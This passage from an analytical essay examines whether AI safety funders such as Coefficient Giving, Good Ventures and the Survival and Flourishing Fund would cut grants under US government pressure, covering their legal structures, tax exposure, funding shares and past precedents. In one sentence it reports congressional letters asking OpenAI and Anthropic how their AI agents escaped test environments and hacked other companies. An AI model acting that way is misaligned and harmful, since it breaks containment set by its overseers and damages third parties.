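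The most serious conflict of interest concerns rules that might help Anthropic. Raji argued that only a few large companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would protect them from competitors. Levine replied that the rules would apply only to the most advanced models, so they would burden OpenAI and Anthropic, not start-ups. A rule can do both, costing a leading company money while keeping out a rival that hopes to catch up. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting it on the company's behalf.

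Moskovitz has pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy. The pledge addresses the suspicion that he wants to get richer, but it also makes his future giving depend partly on the value of a company that his grantees want the government to regulate. In 2023, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Horizon would find that rule hard to follow, because AI policy is the reason many offices want its fellows.

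## Whether AI safety funders would retreat under government pressure

With no known official inquiry into a main AI safety funder, anyone asking whether pressure would make these funders retreat has to forecast. The argument that it would has three premises:

1. The government can impose costs serious enough to worry the funders.
2. Worried funders would cut their grants.
3. Other donors would not replace the money.

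### What the government could take

Coefficient Giving is a group of legal entities. Staff at a limited liability company recommend grants, and several other entities pay for the grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The damage that government pressure could do depends on which entity holds the money.

| Where the money is | What a hostile administration could do | What limits the damage |
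|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation, Moskovitz and Tuna's private foundation | Audit it, tax any forbidden lobbying or election grants, try to revoke its exemption | A contested revocation takes years |
| Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity | Try to revoke its exemption and so end its donors' deductions | It may lobby within limits |
| Donor-advised funds | Frighten the sponsor into refusing a grant | Another sponsor may be bolder |
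| Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Audit it | Donors get no deduction anyway, and it may lobby freely |
| Shares that donors still own | Audit the donors' own taxes | There is no exemption to revoke |
| Foreign funders | Ask whether their American grantees should register under FARA | The IRS cannot revoke a foreign exemption |

Using separate legal entities limits tax penalties more effectively than it protects internal records. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff. A subpoena to the company that employs those staff could therefore expose the reasons for grants that other entities paid.

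Losing its tax exemption would cost a foundation most if it had large untaxed gains. Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate, claims that the Good Ventures Foundation's Anthropic shares rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. If this unconfirmed claim is right, selling the shares would produce a gain of at least $7.2 billion. The tax on that gain would be about $100 million at the foundation rate of 1.39 per cent and about $1.5 billion at the 21 per cent corporate rate. However, the foundation could lose its exemption only if it had broken a rule, and making a lawful grant to a think tank does not break one.

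Many of the newer donors work for AI companies and still own the shares they intend to give, so they could give through a limited liability company instead. This would avoid most charity rules, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

### The most exposed grantees

Policy work is more exposed than technical research because the penalty taxes on lobbying and electioneering apply only to political activity. A foundation that funds a study of how AI systems deceive their users has no reason to worry about them. Officials also have less motive to attack technical work, since the government funds it too. AI Forge, a joint programme of the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million each for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online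 grantmaking platform. Technical groups can still be attacked, however. Bass claimed that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, depends financially on Anthropic's success and so cannot assess the company's models independently.

Grants to foreign groups require more paperwork and attract more suspicion. A private foundation must either supervise such a grant closely or establish that the group is equivalent to an American public charity. If the group also comments on American policy, a senator can ask about the Foreign Agents Registration Act, as Cruz did with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Work with China is even riskier. The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish funder, supports international cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China. If an American group used Astralis money for work in Washington, the funding would be easy to attack.

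If a fiscal sponsor with fifty projects lost its tax exemption, all fifty would lose their tax-exempt sponsor, even if only one had caused the problem. A host organization may also become cautious without any government threat. In August 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had given grants to individuals and small projects. Manifund reports that the outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and "policy-adjacent work". They did not blame the government.

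A donor-advised fund can hide a donor's name, but Congress has started to treat this anonymity as suspicious. In its July 2026 subpoenas, the House Ways and Means Committee alleged that Neville Roy Singham and his wife had used shell companies and donor-advised funds to move money into the United States (King, 2026, *House panel subpoenas three far-left nonprofits*).

### Reasons to expect firmness

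Moskovitz and Tuna control their own giving and do not intend to leave a permanent endowment. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes their ambition to spend down their fortune in their lifetimes, and Tuna has told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching the rate of giving this requires.

A foundation that plans to spend its entire endowment has less to lose if its tax exemption is revoked. The hypothetical $1 billion foundation in the first section stood to lose $196 million if it lost its exemption permanently, and it dropped a $200,000 grant partly for that reason. If it planned instead to run its endowment down to zero in equal steps over twenty years, revocation would cost it about $74 million on the same assumptions. The expected cost of making the grant would fall from $119,000 to $82,000, which is less than the $100,000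 the foundation thinks the grant is worth, so it would make the grant.

The couple also care more about AI safety than the Rockefeller trustees cared about Kinsey, and their spending reflects this. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025 did not stop this growth. But the figures do not show policy work separately, and Coefficient published them just before senior officials began to attack effective altruism by name.

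Coefficient's new head of public policy is starting a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with advanced AI (Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*). This is some evidence against a retreat, because a funder planning to withdraw from policy work would be unlikely to start such a team.

AI safety also has political allies. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August 2026 pressing both companies to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Some Trump supporters want powerful models to require government approval before release. The heads of leading AI companies have also called for slower development, so officials cannot easily present concern about AI safety as an invention of a few donors.

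These allies offer limited protection. Democrats will control the congressional committees from January 2027, but Trump will still control the IRS and the Justice Department. AI safety money is also involved in party politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on election spending by the AI safety side in autumn 2026. Charities are not allowed to take part in campaigns, but a donor who funds both campaigns and charities gives investigators a reason to look for links between them.

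### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The best evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna might retreat is a 2024 decision by their foundation, Good Ventures, that was unrelated to any investigation. Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area, and that by default it would stop expanding into new causes. It said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

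Good Ventures did not list the areas it would not fund. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave one example, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. A commenter added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing.

In the same discussion, Moskovitz wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of the problem, because funding a cause also used up "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which were "more finite than capital". He had looked for areas that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". In terms of the first section's inequality, he dropped grants with a low V and a high expected cost.

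One cost he said he was willing to bear was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He found that work stressful but carried on because he believed in it. But he was not convinced that money for insects did more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to leave insects to a donor who felt strongly about them. If he reacted to a government inquiry in the same way, he would give up the grants he was least sure of and keep the core of the AI safety programme.

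Even so, a small withdrawal of funding can influence many people who keep their grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost Good Ventures' support, told Moskovitz that staff and grantees had become wary of displeasing him. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", though he had not intended one. He was using the phrase loosely, to mean fear of a donor rather than of the state. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Habryka also claimed that Open Philanthropy had begun to require grants to be obviously low in reputational risk, whereas before they only had to be low in risk. Habryka had an interest in the dispute, but his claim is consistent with how staff tend to act cautiously when they have to guess what a donor will tolerate.

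Habryka also warned that visible sensitivity to criticism would invite more of it. Much of the criticism that bothered Moskovitz came from effective altruists on a forum, and the warning applies more strongly when the critic is a hostile official. Having few decision-makers is also a drawback here, because the donors are a couple who hold two of the four board seats at Coefficient's company, and a stressful year for them could affect the whole field.

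Good Ventures later partly reversed its withdrawal. On 1 October 2025, six days after Trump signed NSPM-7, Berger's organisation reported that Good Ventures was again open to research on digital minds and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. In 2026 Moskovitz agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a funding scheme that Habryka launched.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn set up and Moskovitz joined in 2026, has shown a similar sensitivity. In October 2026 it withdrew a recommended grant because of a researcher's public statements. That was a response to new information rather than a chilling effect. But according to Manifund, the company that runs the fund also says it does not want to recommend work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". A nervous funder could apply that standard to almost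 any protest group.

### Foundations with more to lose elsewhere

Mainstream foundations have also entered AI work. In October 2025, MacArthur, Ford and eight others announced Humanity AI, a coalition that planned to spend $500 million over five years, largely on AI's effects on work, education, culture and democracy. That is an average of $10 million a year from each member. MacArthur has about $9 billion in assets, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. If it earns 5 per cent on them, its tax exemption saves it about $88 million a year.

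These foundations therefore have more reason than Coefficient to drop AI grants under pressure. Ford had already received a letter from a Senate committee, and Vance had attacked it by name, for reasons unrelated to AI. A board defending its civil rights or climate programmes might decide not to defend AI policy grants as well. The direct loss to AI safety would be small, because MacArthur gives little to work on catastrophic risk and Hewlett concentrates on cybersecurity. For the same reason, neither is likely to step in if Coefficient leaves.

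### How much money the field would lose

The size of the loss depends heavily on the largest funder's share. The entries in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion in expected AI safety giving for the year. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion, or 54 per cent. The entries for 2025 add up to $566 million, of which Coefficient gave 72 per cent.

These shares are rough because the bulletin leaves several donors out of its totals and counts twice some of the money Coefficient gives to other funders. The second-largest entry for 2026 is an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of these grants by November. Without that entry, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent.

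One critic who mapped the field attributes about 71 per cent of its $2.9 billion in grants, or $2.1 billion, to Coefficient. The total combines past and projected grants, so the percentage does not describe any single year's budget. It is close to Coefficient's share for 2025 but too high for 2026.

No good estimate exists for policy work alone. Coefficient's share there may well be higher than 54 per cent, since the OpenAI Foundation, for one, is unlikely to pay for campaigns to regulate OpenAI. If a funder with share s of the field's money cuts its grants by a fraction c, and others replace a fraction r of the cut, the field loses

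s × c × (1 − r)

The example below assumes that a policy field receives $100 million a year, the largest funder cuts 30 per cent of its grants, and other funders replace a quarter of the cut.

| Largest funder's share | 70% | 54% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | $21 million | $16.2 million | $4.5 million |
| Replaced by others | $5.3 million | $4.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Loss to the field | 16% | 12% | 3% |
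| Increase the others need to make | 18% | 9% | 1% |

When a field depends heavily on one funder, a cut by that funder is both larger and harder for others to replace. If the largest funder provides 70 per cent of the field's money, the others must raise their own giving by 18 per cent to replace a quarter of the cut. If it provides 15 per cent, they need to give only 1 per cent more, and could probably replace far more than a quarter. Fear could also lead the other funders to cut their own grants. If they cut them by a tenth in the 70 per cent case, the field would lose 24 per cent of its funding.

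The 2024 withdrawal is mixed evidence on how readily donors replace each other. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, agreed to support one research group's work on insects through 2026, but the group's other invertebrate work and its wild animal projects still lacked secure funding. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy told potential donors it could usually offer them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas. This was a fundraising appeal, but such grants should have been scarce if other donors had filled those gaps quickly.

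The owners of Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares as planned, Berger told Smith. The estimate uses another analyst's model and assumes that donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. Most of that money might not go to AI safety. *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile article in Pirate Wires, predicts that donors will give much of the new wealth through Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. If so, the field would have more donors but still depend on the judgement of a few organisations. Coefficient says it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025.

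The new donors would also be vulnerable, as Moskovitz is, to a fall in Anthropic's value. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. A government that damaged Anthropic's business would reduce the wealth of both the largest funder and its likely replacements, without acting against any charity directly.

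### Past cases compared

| Past case | Likeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller's grants to Kinsey | A controversial subject and a rich funder | Sex research was marginal to Rockefeller; AI safety is central to Coefficient |
| Ford's gift to the Fund for the Republic | Large sums, committed for years | Ford gave up control; Coefficient decides on renewals |
| The Children's Investment Fund Foundation's departure | A living donor and a political threat | Groups abroad could take over its programmes; nobody can lobby Congress from abroad without FARA questions |
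| The blocked gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center | Donors relying on donor-advised funds | The sponsors had no commitment to the cause |
| The subpoenas to Singham's network | Several groups with one main donor | The committee alleges links to a foreign government |

The Singham case suggests that an inquiry might start with grantees, since the committee subpoenaed the groups rather than the donor in Shanghai. Dorgan (2026), in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*, reports that BreakThrough News and The People's Forum accused the committee of McCarthyism and argued that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment. Small AI policy groups would face the same choice between fighting and complying, and most would need their funder to pay the lawyers.

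After 1969, foundations kept funding social change but favoured established organisations. A retreat from AI safety would probably look similar. Coefficient could move $50 million from advocacy groups to university laboratories without changing its total spending on AI safety.

### Early signs of a retreat

The mix of grants will therefore be more informative than the total, but outsiders have to read it carefully because Coefficient's public database lags behind its grantmaking. On 1 November 2026 the database listed 75 grants for that year from Coefficient's main AI fund, worth $240.6 million, against 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, even though Coefficient said its commitments had roughly tripled in 2026. The database did not yet include a $160 million grant, Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, to a new research organisation called Resolution.

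Two other changes could reflect caution about government pressure, or they could be routine. Coefficient said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. Longview removed a web page that gave its $200 million target for 2026.

A few signs would be harder to explain away:

- Coefficient declines to renew several policy groups soon after an official letter, while it renews technical groups of similar quality.
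- Grant agreements begin to forbid lawful activity, such as all contact with legislators.
- Funders ask grantees to remove their names from websites, or move existing grants into anonymous vehicles.
- Grantees with no legal problem report that programme officers now discourage work on regulation, protests or China.

If AI safety funders retreated, their programme officers would probably start by discouraging applications, which they can do long before a refusal would appear in any database. This form of retreat would also be the hardest to confirm.

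### Protections and their costs

| Protection | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pay several years' money in advance | The funder cannot easily stop if the work goes badly |
| Find several funders for each grantee | More applications and reports, and more donors who might take fright |
| Give through a company or a social welfare organisation | No tax deduction for the gift, and less public information |
| Give away shares in AI companies | Lost returns that could have paid for more grants |
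| Put lobbying in a separate organisation | A second board, bank account and set of lawyers |
| Leave a fiscal sponsor and get an exemption | Fees, delay and administrative staff |
| Set up a legal defence fund | Less money for the work itself |

Paying in advance probably protects grantees most, as the Fund for the Republic found when Ford turned against its leaders. Coefficient has moved toward this with a $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A multiyear grant protects the grantee only if the funder has already paid or cannot legally withdraw.

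Adding funders has become easier. Moskovitz and Tallinn together supplied the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Astralis has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. That rule helps Astralis rebut accusations of industry influence, but it also excludes many of the people most likely to give.

Coefficient has responded to the same charge differently. In October 2026 it said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep their policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies that regulation would affect. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so the promise could be expensive. It does not remove the conflict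 critics mention most, Moskovitz's older stake in Anthropic.

To do more political advocacy, the billionaire donors John and Laura Arnold adopted a more flexible legal structure in 2019, forming a limited liability company (LLC) to spend through their foundation, a donor-advised fund and a social welfare organisation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *John and Laura Arnold Join Other Billionaires* (2019). Money already in a private foundation cannot go back to its donors, so a similar change by AI safety funders would mostly help with future gifts. It would also make their giving harder to follow. Stanley Katz told Inside Philanthropy, in *What Exactly Is a Philanthropic LLC?*, that he considered the weak disclosure duties of LLCs one of the law's greatest flaws. AI safety funders already face accusations of hidden influence, and disclosing less would make those accusations more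 believable.

Moskovitz once suggested giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that he would not have to answer for every grant. His team told him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. He came to agree, partly because many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had made a grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin.
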